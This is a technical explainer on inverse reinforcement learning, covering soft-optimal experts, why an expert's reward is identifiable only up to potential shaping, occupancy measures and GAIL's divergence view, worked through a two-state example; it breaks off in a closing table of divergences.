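# What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, occupancy matching and IQ-Learn identify about an expert's reward

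## Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an agent was pursuing from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, which is a numerical score for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem matters because people can often perform a task well, such as driving, without being able to write down a reward for it. Several widely used methods, including generative adversarial imitation learning, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and IQ-Learn, use an expert's recorded behaviour to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function that researchers commonly treat as a reward.

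Whether that function should be called a reward depends on what it can predict. Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment can copy the policy and ignore the reward. The reward becomes useful when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of 1976. Lucas argued that people's decision rules shift with their circumstances, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the new ones, and a valid forecast requires knowledge of the specific rewards that people face. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with so little variation that neither past data nor a faithful copy of car buyers' behaviour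 could show how the country would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues inferred consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same preferences imply under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off and raise more revenue.

### The soft-optimal expert

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, a finite set of actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a reward r(s,a), a discount γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics P(s'|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s' given the current state and action. A reward t steps from now is weighted by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value at s is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it from s onwards.

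An example with two states and two actions is enough to illustrate most of what follows with numbers. Action 1 always leads to state 1, and action 2 always leads to state 2. The reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, whichever action the agent takes there, and the discount factor is γ = 0.5.

An agent who maximises value and nothing else will, ties aside, take the same best action every time it visits a state. In the example it always chooses action 2. Most current methods assume a different sort of expert, one who also receives a bonus for unpredictability. The entropy of the choice in state s, H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy-regularised control means choosing π to maximise the expected value of

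Σ_t γ^t [ r(s_t,a_t) + λ H(π(·|s_t)) ],

where the weight λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The maximiser is the soft-optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the attraction: human demonstrators frequently deviate from the optimum, and the bonus lets the model treat a poor action as a random mistake, where a strict maximiser would make it impossible.

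The form of the soft-optimal policy follows in a few lines. Let the soft value V(s) be the most that an agent can collect from s onwards, bonuses included, and let the soft Q-function be the reward now plus the discounted soft value of the next state, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s'). The agent in state s then has only to pick probabilities q_a that maximise Σ_a q_a Q(s,a) − λ Σ_a q_a log q_a. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the q_a sum to one, makes Q(s,a) − λ log q_a the same number for every action. So q_a is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and after normalising,

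π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_a' exp(Q(s,a')/λ).

This is the softmax rule. Putting it back into the one-step problem gives V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and putting that into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · λ log Σ_a' exp(Q(s',a')/λ).

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves for λ = 1 that applying the right-hand side to any two Q-functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size, so exactly one bounded Q solves the equation. The reward and the dynamics therefore determine Q, and Q determines the policy.

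From here on, λ = 1 unless stated otherwise. The softmax rule can then also be written as log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The right-hand side is the action's soft advantage, which is always negative and closer to zero for better actions.

In the two-state example, the next state depends only on the action, so V(2) exceeds V(1) by the difference in immediate reward, which is 1. After discounting, moving to state 2 is therefore worth 0.5 more than moving to state 1, and the expert chooses action 2 with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.62, in both states. The soft values are about 1.95 for state 1 and 2.95 for state 2, and the soft advantages are about −0.47 for action 2 and −0.97 for action 1.

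### What an imperfect expert gives away

An expert who sometimes takes the worse action reveals more than one who never does. Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'),

so an observer who counts choices learns by how much the expert prefers one action to another. In the example the odds of 0.62 to 0.38 are about 1.65, and the logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, the very difference in Q. Cao and colleagues note that the counts converge on the true policy, and on the true dynamics too, if the record is long enough and every state is reachable from every other.

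If an expert always picks the best action, its behaviour shows only that each chosen action has at least as high a value as the alternatives. Such an expert heads for state 2 whether the reward there is 1 or 1,000. Cao and colleagues point out that any such expert is also consistent with a constant reward, which makes every action optimal, and with a reward that assigns an arbitrary positive number to the actions the expert chose and zero to all others.

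The extra information depends on the softmax model's assumption that the expert makes inferior choices more often when less is at stake. If the expert errs for another reason, such as misjudging a particular road, the observer will infer the wrong Q-differences. The unit of the reward also depends on λ. Doubling both r and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish large stakes and a large taste for randomness from small amounts of each.

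Economists derived the same formulas without assuming that agents value randomness. In a dynamic discrete choice model, which Rust developed in 1987 from McFadden's earlier work on one-off choices, the agent's payoff from each action is r(s,a) plus a shock ε(a) that only the agent sees. The agent always takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so its choices look random only to the observer. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), the probability that the agent chooses action a is exactly the softmax, and the expected value of the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a) is, up to a constant, the log-sum-exp that appears in the soft value.

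Kang proves the equivalence in full. When the shocks in one model have mean zero and unit scale and λ = 1 in the other, both models have the same Q, policy and distribution over trajectories. An observer therefore cannot distinguish them using data on states and actions, however much there is. Rawat and Rust find it unclear, from an economic standpoint, why individuals should care about the entropy of their own policy. This is a fair doubt about the psychology, but it does not affect what an observer can infer. Because the models are equivalent, results about recovering rewards carry over between the two fields, including those that rely on econometricians' usual assumption that the reward of one action in each state is known.

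### Occupancy measures and the flow identity

Several of the later methods never compare policies directly. They compare the places that policies go. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair,

ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. If the expert in the two-state example starts in state 1, its shares are 0.69 for state 1 and 0.31 for state 2. Averaging any reward over ρ_π gives 1−γ times the policy's expected discounted return, so ρ_π is all we need to know about a policy to calculate that return for a given reward.

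It also determines the policy itself. Dividing ρ(s,a) by Σ_a' ρ(s,a') returns π(a|s), provided the policy visits s; in a state the policy never reaches, the division is zero by zero and the occupancy says nothing about what the agent would do there. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state the correspondence as one-to-one, following Syed and colleagues, and describe which functions are possible occupancies. In normalised form, ρ must be non-negative and satisfy, for every state s,

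Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_s',a' P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a').

The share of time spent in state s comes partly from episodes that start there and partly from episodes that arrive from other states. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy also matches the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

The flow constraints have a consequence that recurs in nearly every derivation in this field. For any function V of the state, and for the occupancy of any policy,

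E_ρ[ V(s) − γ V(s') ] = (1−γ) E_p₀[ V(s₀) ].

To see this, write the average of V(s) as (1−γ) times the sum of γ^t E[V(s_t)] over t = 0, 1, 2, .... The average of γV(s') is (1−γ) times the sum of γ^(t+1) E[V(s_(t+1))], which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves only the t = 0 term, (1−γ)E[V(s_0)]. In the two-state example, the average of V(s) is 2.26 and half the average of V(s') is 1.29. The difference is 0.97, which is half of V(1) = 1.95.

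Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) prove the identity in *IQ-Learn* for a policy's own value function, then extend it to any valid occupancy, including that of a different policy. The right-hand side does not depend on the policy, so adding V(s) − γV(s') to a reward, for any V, shifts every policy's average reward by the same constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this kind of change, called potential shaping. It is the source of the ambiguity that affects every method in this family.

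### The maximum causal entropy problem

The problem of recovering an objective from optimal behaviour dates back at least to 1964, when Kalman posed it for quadratic costs. Ng and Russell (2000) brought it into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They argued that the reward was worth recovering because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They also recognised that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, so they used heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

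Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the heuristics with a probability model in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. They fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The most likely routes under the model shared 78.8% of their distance with routes held back for testing, against 72.4% for a model that simply predicted the fastest route. (Google Maps has since fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of.)

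The 2008 model is exact only where actions have deterministic outcomes. For random dynamics it is an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, so maximising it creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrects this by using causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. In normalised form it is H(π) = E_ρ_π[−log π(a|s)]. The learner looks for the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match the expert's average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers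 on the matching constraints.

Ho and Ermon consider the same problem with the features removed, so that the reward may be any function of state and action. They write it with costs; with rewards it is

max over r of { E_ρ_E[r] − max over π of ( E_ρ_π[r] + H(π) ) },

where ρ_E is the occupancy of the expert policy π_E. The inner maximisation finds the strongest competitor under a candidate reward, and the outer one looks for a reward under which even that competitor does no better than the expert. Because π_E is itself one of the policies in the inner problem, the expression in braces can never exceed −H(π_E). It reaches that ceiling exactly when π_E is soft-optimal for r.

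In the example, the entropy term makes the true reward score higher than the all-zero reward. Under the true reward the expert averages 0.31 and the best soft return is 0.97, so the objective is −0.66, which is minus the expert's entropy. The all-zero reward scores 0 − log 2 = −0.69. Without the entropy term it would score 0, the highest score available, and would tie with every other reward that makes the expert optimal. The maximum causal entropy problem therefore rules out the all-zero reward, at least for an expert who does not choose uniformly at random. It cannot choose among behaviour-equivalent rewards, meaning those with the same soft-optimal policy in the given environment, and there is one of these for every function of the state.

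### Policy, reward and transfer

Three claims about a method of this kind are easily confused: that its exact solution determines the expert's policy, that this solution determines the expert's reward, and that the reward the method returns would still predict the expert's behaviour after the dynamics change.

The claim about the policy is the weakest. With unlimited data, counting the expert's actions reveals the policy in every state the expert visits, so reproducing that policy is no evidence that an algorithm's reward is correct. A reward is identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. An objective can have a unique optimum without identifying the reward, because a designer can always add a penalty that selects one reward, such as the smallest that fits the data. The selected reward then reflects the penalty as much as it reflects the expert.

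An inferred reward can be wrong and still transfer to a new environment, because some errors never affect behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless in any environment, and Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about changed circumstances hold even when the data leave the reward partly undetermined. Other predictions fail badly. Rawat and Rust consider the "trivial estimator" r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s), which takes the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities as the reward. In the two-state example, r̂ is −0.47 for action 2 and −0.97 for action 1 in either state. The soft value under r̂ is zero everywhere, because the exponentials of r̂ sum to one, so the softmax rule recovers the expert's policy exactly.

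If the two actions' destinations are swapped, so that action 1 leads to the rewarded state, the real expert switches and takes action 1 with probability 0.62. An agent trained on r̂ still takes action 2 with probability 0.62, and so reaches the unrewarded state more often than not, because r̂ only encodes the copied policy. It is a soft advantage, which mixes an action's immediate reward with the value of the state the action led to before the swap. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a closely related confusion between goals that people hold for their own sake and goals that serve as means to them. It constructs a simple example in which even slightly mixing the two in the learned reward leads to poor performance under the true one.

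## The limit on what one expert in one environment can show

The logarithm of the expert's policy is only one of infinitely many rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour. Cao and colleagues found a formula for all of them. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any discount γ below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

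r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s').

Even an observer who knows π, P, γ and λ perfectly can therefore choose any v and get a reward that fits the expert's behaviour exactly.

### Proof and count

At most one reward makes a given policy π soft-optimal with a given soft value function v. For a soft-optimal policy, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the reward plus the expected discounted soft value of the next state. Setting V = v and solving for the reward gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s,a], where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state.

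It remains to check that the formula's reward really has v as its soft value. With this reward and with v as the value of the next state, Q(s,a) is λ log π(a|s) + v(s), because the next-state terms cancel. The soft value of s is then

λ log Σ_a exp( log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s),

since the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one bounded solution, by the contraction property that Kang proves, and the softmax rule then returns π. (Cao and colleagues get uniqueness differently. They apply Jensen's inequality at the states where the gap between v and the true soft value is largest and smallest, and find that the gap must be zero.)

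With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The policy provides |A| − 1 independent facts per state, because the action probabilities sum to 1, so it provides |S|(|A| − 1) in all. That leaves |S| free numbers, which are the values of v. A longer record does not determine them, because it only improves the estimates of π and P, and the theorem already takes both as known. One of the free numbers is harmless, because adding a constant c to v in every state only adds (1−γ)c to every reward.

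Econometricians had reached much the same conclusion two decades earlier. Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are not identified in general, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined the degree of underidentification. Their model has two periods and allows any known continuous distribution, such as the Gumbel, for the agent's private shocks. Once one fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the agent's preferences over one reference alternative in both periods, exactly one set of payoffs for the remaining alternatives fits the observed choices. If one fixes them at other values, some set of payoffs still fits. Magnac and Thesmar also found that two popular remedies, assuming a final period and assuming a state that the agent can never leave, add no identifying power.

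### The two-state example in full

In the two-state example, V(2) = V(1) + 1, so the soft Bellman equation for state 1 reduces to V(1) = 0.5 V(1) + log(1 + e^0.5). To three decimals, this gives V(1) = 1.948 and V(2) = 2.948. In both states, the expert's log probabilities are −0.474 for action 2 and −0.974 for action 1.

An observer who does not know the reward has four numbers to find. Writing the state first and the action second, the theorem gives

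r(1,1) = −0.974 + 0.5 v(1)

r(1,2) = −0.474 + v(1) − 0.5 v(2)

r(2,1) = −0.974 + v(2) − 0.5 v(1)

r(2,2) = −0.474 + 0.5 v(2).

The true soft values give the true rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1. Any other pair of values gives a different reward with the same policy. Raising both values equally only adds a constant to every reward, so only the gap δ = v(2) − v(1) matters. Setting r(1,1) = 0 removes the constant, and the four rewards become 0, (1−δ)/2, δ and (1+δ)/2. The table shows the true reward and two others with the same policy. Its last column gives the behaviour each reward predicts if the actions' destinations are swapped, as in the test of log π above.

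| Reward | δ | r(1,1) | r(1,2) | r(2,1) | r(2,2) | Probability of action 1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Taste for action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Aversion to state 2 | −9 | 0 | 5 | −9 | −4 | 0.00007 |

The second row describes an expert who is indifferent between the states and prefers action 2. This reward is again log π plus a constant. In the third row, the value of state 2 is 9 lower than that of state 1, yet this expert also moves there with probability 0.62. From either state, action 2 gives 5 more immediate reward than action 1. The lower value of state 2 takes away 4.5 after discounting, which leaves action 2 with a net advantage of 0.5, the same as for the true expert.

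After the swap, these experts behave differently. The immediate reward for action 1 is (δ−1)/2 higher than for action 2, and action 1 now leads to the state whose value is higher by δ, which adds δ/2 after discounting. The log-odds of action 1 are therefore δ − 0.5. Since δ can be any number, rewards in the family can produce any probability of action 1 strictly between 0 and 1, so the expert's behaviour before the swap does not narrow that range. An observer who knew that the reward did not depend on the action, as one form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning assumes, would have to set δ = 1.

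### Realised and expected next states

Subtracting the formula for one choice of v from the formula for another removes the policy term. What remains is

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = w(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) w(s'), with w = v₁ − v₂.

This is potential shaping again. For agents without an entropy bonus, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to soft-optimal agents.

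In the 1999 version, Ng, Harada and Russell's agent receives w(s) − γw(s') for the state s' it actually reaches, whereas the formula above averages w(s') over the possible next states under one particular P. While P stays fixed, the two have the same effect on behaviour, because the agent maximises an expectation. Their effects can differ once P changes, so the distinction matters for transfer.

The third row of the table illustrates this. It differs from the true reward by shaping with w(1) = 0 and w(2) = −10, which adds a bonus of 5 for moving from state 1 to state 2. If the bonus is attached to that transition, action 1 earns it after the swap, and an agent trained on the shaped reward behaves exactly as the true expert would. A reward stored as a function of state and action instead keeps the 5 on action 2, which now leads back to state 1. Potential shaping in the original sense is therefore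 harmless under any dynamics, given the same discount. The damage comes from shaping terms that were computed under the old dynamics and stored in r(s,a).

Learning a reward R(s,a,s') that also depends on the next state does not avoid the problem, because behaviour in one environment does not reveal how the reward for an action divides among its possible next states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a soft-optimal policy determines R up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which is any change in R(s,a,s') that keeps its expected value under P. S'-redistribution includes arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen under P. In the example, one such transition is taking action 1 in state 1 and landing in state 2, which the swap makes possible.

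Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward, any new dynamics and any function of state and action, some redistributed reward has that function as its expected value under the new dynamics at every state-action pair where the dynamics differ. They note that this depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Restricting rewards to the form r(s,a) rules out redistribution, but Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it still allows shaping by the expected value of an arbitrary potential, so the |S| free numbers of the theorem remain. Adamczyk and colleagues claim that every policy-preserving change must have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). This is right about expected rewards, but when rewards can vary with the next state, S'-redistribution also preserves the policy under fixed dynamics and need not have that form.

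### Wrong assumptions about the expert

The results so far assume that the observer knows λ, γ and P, and that the expert is soft-optimal. An error in λ does the least harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward, up to potential shaping. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so do predictions if the observer makes them with the same wrong λ. The error shows up only when someone compares the inferred reward with a quantity in known units, such as money.

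An observer cannot infer the discount factor γ from behaviour either. The theorem holds for every discount factor, so each assumed γ has its own family of rewards that fit perfectly. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with the extreme case, in which a static model (γ = 0) fits as well as any dynamic one. In the table, the taste for action 2 fits at every discount factor because it makes both states equally valuable. Magnac and Thesmar show that the observer can solve for γ if they know that a one-period departure from the reference choice is worth the same in two situations, and the situations differ enough in what follows.

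Without such knowledge, a wrong γ can reverse the expert's apparent preferences. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.5. One reward that then fits perfectly assigns 0 and −1.3 to actions 1 and 2 in state 1, and 2 and 0.7 in state 2. This makes state 2 worth 2 more than state 1. At γ = 0.9, the net advantage of action 2 is 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5, the correct value. At the true γ of 0.5, it is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, so an agent trained on this reward prefers action 1.

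Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If shaping and redistribution do not affect an expert's policy, then an observer must have both γ and P exactly right to guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The requirement on γ does not apply in environments where actions do not affect the next state. They find the sensitivity to γ surprising, since researchers tend to choose it somewhat arbitrarily. They presume that a small error leads to similar policies, but leave that case to later work. The two-state example suggests some caution, because with an assumed discount of 0.51, any reward in the fitted family with δ above 50 still makes action 1 the better choice at the true discount. The harm from a small error therefore depends on which member of the family the algorithm returns.

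The remaining assumption is that the expert is soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate show that if the expert instead always takes the best action, its behaviour does not even determine the ranking of policies. They also find that a method that assumes strict optimality is not robust to any misspecification.

The expert may instead be Boltzmann-rational, choosing actions by a softmax of the ordinary optimal Q-function, with no entropy bonus for future choices. In the two-state example, this expert behaves exactly like a soft-optimal one, because the ordinary values of the states also differ by 1. The two kinds of expert behave differently when some states offer more choice than others. For example, if one state has ten actions and another has only one, and every action gives zero reward and ends the episode, a Boltzmann-rational expert values the two states equally. At λ = 1, a soft-optimal expert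 values the first state more by log 10, or about 2.3. An observer who wrongly assumes soft optimality will therefore explain the Boltzmann-rational expert's lack of preference for the first state by a penalty of about 2.3 on each of its ten actions, or by an equivalent change to the reward.

Soft optimality is a fairly fragile assumption. Skalse and Abate prove that it still recovers the right ranking of policies when the observer has the wrong λ, but not under any other misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same limit for the full ranking, but it recovers the right *optimal* policies from any expert who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. A soft-optimal expert may not meet that condition, because it may most often choose a worse action that leaves more options available later.

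Humans fit none of these models well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically and are sensitive to risk. They also report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in rewards inferred with a wrong model of behaviour, and smaller errors as the model improved. Learning the model of behaviour from the same record as the reward does not easily solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations always has degenerate solutions available.

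### Questions with an answer

Some questions have the same answer under every reward in the family. The most useful is which of two policies earns more in the original environment. Differences in return do not depend on v, because shaping shifts every policy's return equally. Starting from state 1, always taking action 2 earns 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 1 under the true reward, and always taking action 1 earns 0. Under the aversion to state 2, the first policy earns 5 − 4(0.5 + 0.25 + ...) = 1 and the second earns 0. An observer can work out from the expert's mistakes that always taking action 2 would be best, and that the expert, who earns 0.62, loses 0.38 through its randomness. The ranking also holds for any distribution of starting states.

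Skalse and Abate prove that, conversely, two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A soft-optimal policy at a known λ determines the constant but not the shaping or redistribution, so it determines slightly more than the ranking. It does not determine which state the expert would rather be in, because that depends on the sign of δ and the table contains both signs.

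Magnac and Thesmar identify a quantity of the same kind when the reference payoffs are unknown. It is the value of choosing some alternative now and the reference alternative next period, minus the value of choosing the reference alternative in both periods, with optimal choices afterwards in each case. With action 1 as the reference, this difference is 0.5 for action 2 under all three rewards in the table.

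Measuring how far an inferred reward is from the true one requires first removing the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) do this with a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). One version picks any fixed policy, computes its value function V under each reward, and subtracts V(s) − γE[V(s')] from that reward. With a policy that chooses uniformly at random, all three rewards in the table reduce to −0.25 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. Dividing each result by its size removes differences of scale, and an ordinary distance is then taken between the results. Skalse and Abate prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, meaning the true return lost by switching to a policy whose return is at least as high under the wrong reward. The distance depends on P and γ, so the three rewards are at distance zero in the original environment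 but not after the swap.

Another response is to pick one reward from the family by convention. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose it by least squares, weighting states and actions by how often the expert visits them, and bound the error in estimating it from finite data. They say that their rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. More data brings the estimate closer to that representative, which may still be a poor guide to what the expert would do in another environment.

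Other kinds of evidence can narrow the family of possible rewards. Cao and colleagues use a second environment or discount factor. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare short stretches of behaviour, down to single transitions, and who err more often when the total rewards are close. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, one can recover the reward of every possible transition. Comparisons of complete trajectories cannot rule out a form of potential shaping. Even the short comparisons do not determine the reward of transitions that cannot occur in the original environment.

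## Generative adversarial imitation learning and occupancy matching

People usually infer a reward so they can train an agent on it. Ho and Ermon asked which policy this two-step procedure produces when the reward may be any function of state and action. They found that a learner can reach the same policy by matching the expert's occupancy measure, without computing a reward first. Their algorithm for this matching is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

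### Reward inference as a dual problem

Given only a finite record, an unrestricted reward will overfit, so Ho and Ermon add a convex penalty ψ(r) to the maximum causal entropy problem. Reward inference then solves

max over r of { E_ρ_E[r] − max over π of ( E_ρ_π[r] + H(π) ) − ψ(r) },

and reinforcement learning on the solution r̃ finds the policy that maximises E_ρ_π[r̃] + H(π).

Their derivation first replaces policies with occupancies. A policy's average reward is a complicated function of its action probabilities but a linear function of its occupancy, and the flow constraints make the set of possible occupancies convex. The causal entropy, written as H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a) / Σ_a' ρ(s,a') ), is strictly concave in ρ. A single function now covers both steps:

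L(ρ,r) = Σ_s,a (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a)) r(s,a) − H(ρ) − ψ(r).

Reward inference minimises L over ρ for each candidate r, then picks the r with the highest minimum. Since L is convex in ρ and concave in r, the minimax theorem allows the two operations to change places, and r̃ forms a saddle point with some occupancy. After the exchange, the inner problem is to maximise Σ (ρ_E − ρ) r − ψ(r) over r. Its maximum is, by definition, the convex conjugate ψ* evaluated at ρ_E − ρ. The saddle-point occupancy therefore minimises

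ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π).

(Ho and Ermon use costs, c = −r, so their formula has ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).) At a saddle point, this occupancy also minimises L with r fixed at r̃, so it is soft-optimal for r̃. Strict convexity allows only one such occupancy, so reinforcement learning on r̃ yields the same one.

If ψ is constant, ψ* is infinite unless the occupancies are equal. The problem then becomes maximising entropy subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state and action, and r̃(s,a) is the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. These multipliers are not unique, because every occupancy satisfies |S| flow equations, which make |S| of the matching constraints redundant. Adding V(s) − γE[V(s')] to the multipliers therefore leaves L unchanged for any function V of the state, so the duality leaves the same |S| free numbers that Cao and colleagues found.

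### From a penalty to a classifier

Exact matching is useless with a finite record of the expert's behavior, because most state-action pairs never occur in the record and the learner would have to avoid them all. Older apprenticeship-learning methods correspond to a ψ that is zero for rewards that are weighted sums of a few chosen features and infinite for all others. These methods scale well, but they may fail to imitate an expert whose reward is not such a sum.

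Ho and Ermon's penalty allows any positive reward:

ψ(r) = E_ρ_E[ r − log(1 − e^(−r)) ] if r > 0 everywhere, and infinity otherwise.

To see what it does, write r = −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes E_ρ_E[−log(1 − D) − log D], and its first part cancels the expert's average reward. This leaves

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over D of { E_ρ_E[log D(s,a)] + E_ρ_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] },

which is the objective of a classifier trained to output 1 for the expert's data and 0 for the learner's. This classifier is the discriminator. At each state-action pair, the derivative ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D) is zero at

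D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

Substituting D* gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, and GAIL minimises this quantity minus λH(π). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), from each occupancy to their midpoint. It is zero only when the two occupancies are equal. In practice, the policy and the discriminator are neural networks. The algorithm runs the current policy, updates the discriminator with a gradient step, and then updates the policy with a small step, using the discriminator's output as a reward.

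### What a match determines

With λ = 0, unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, the solution is ρ_π = ρ_E. GAIL therefore identifies the expert's occupancy, which determines the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

At an exact match, the discriminator contains no information about the expert's reward. D* is 1/2 everywhere, so its log-odds are 0 and the reward −log(1 − D*) is log 2, about 0.69, for every state and action. An agent that maximises this constant reward plus an entropy bonus chooses uniformly at random. In the two-state example, it takes action 2 with probability 0.5, against the expert's 0.62, and swapping the actions' destinations does not change its behaviour. The logarithm of the expert's policy is a better reward, since it at least reproduces the original behaviour. This is consistent with the duality, because at λ = 0 the agent receives no entropy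 bonus, so a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

Fitting a Q-function after matching occupancies does not recover the reward either. Kang points out that equal occupancies make only the averages of Bellman errors equal. Errors at different state-action pairs can cancel in an average, but recovering the reward requires the Bellman equation to hold at each pair.

Stopping training before the learner matches the expert does not help, because the optimal discriminator's log-odds are then log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which depends on the learner as much as on the expert. If the learner in the two-state example chooses at random, the log-odds are 0.5 higher for action 2 than for action 1 in both states. If the learner instead takes action 2 nine times in ten, they are 1.7 higher for action 1. The expert is the same in both cases, and the log-odds only indicate how the learner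 has to change to match it.

A positive entropy weight λ prevents an exact match unless the expert already has the greatest possible entropy. When the occupancies are equal, a small move towards randomness raises the divergence in proportion to the square of the move but raises the entropy in direct proportion, so the learner gains by moving a little. At λ = 0.1 in the two-state example, the learner takes action 2 with probability 0.604, compared with the expert's 0.622, and the optimal discriminator ranges from about 0.485 to 0.515. These small deviations carry information about the expert's reward, scaled down by λ. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all their experiments except some on one task.

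### Other divergences

The loss of the reward at a match also occurs with f-divergences other than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let u = ρ_E/ρ_π. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over ρ_π, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) minimise most such divergences by training a function T(s,a) to maximise E_ρ_E[T] − E_ρ_π[f*(T)]. They show that this method is another special case of Ho and Ermon's framework. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero at each state-action pair gives T = f'(u). This formula also holds for the forward KL, but their method does not work there, so they train the learner on the reward −u log u instead.

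| Divergence | f(u) | Optimal output T | T at a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | u log u − (1+u) log((1+u)/2) | log(2u/(1+u)), which is log 2D* | 0 |
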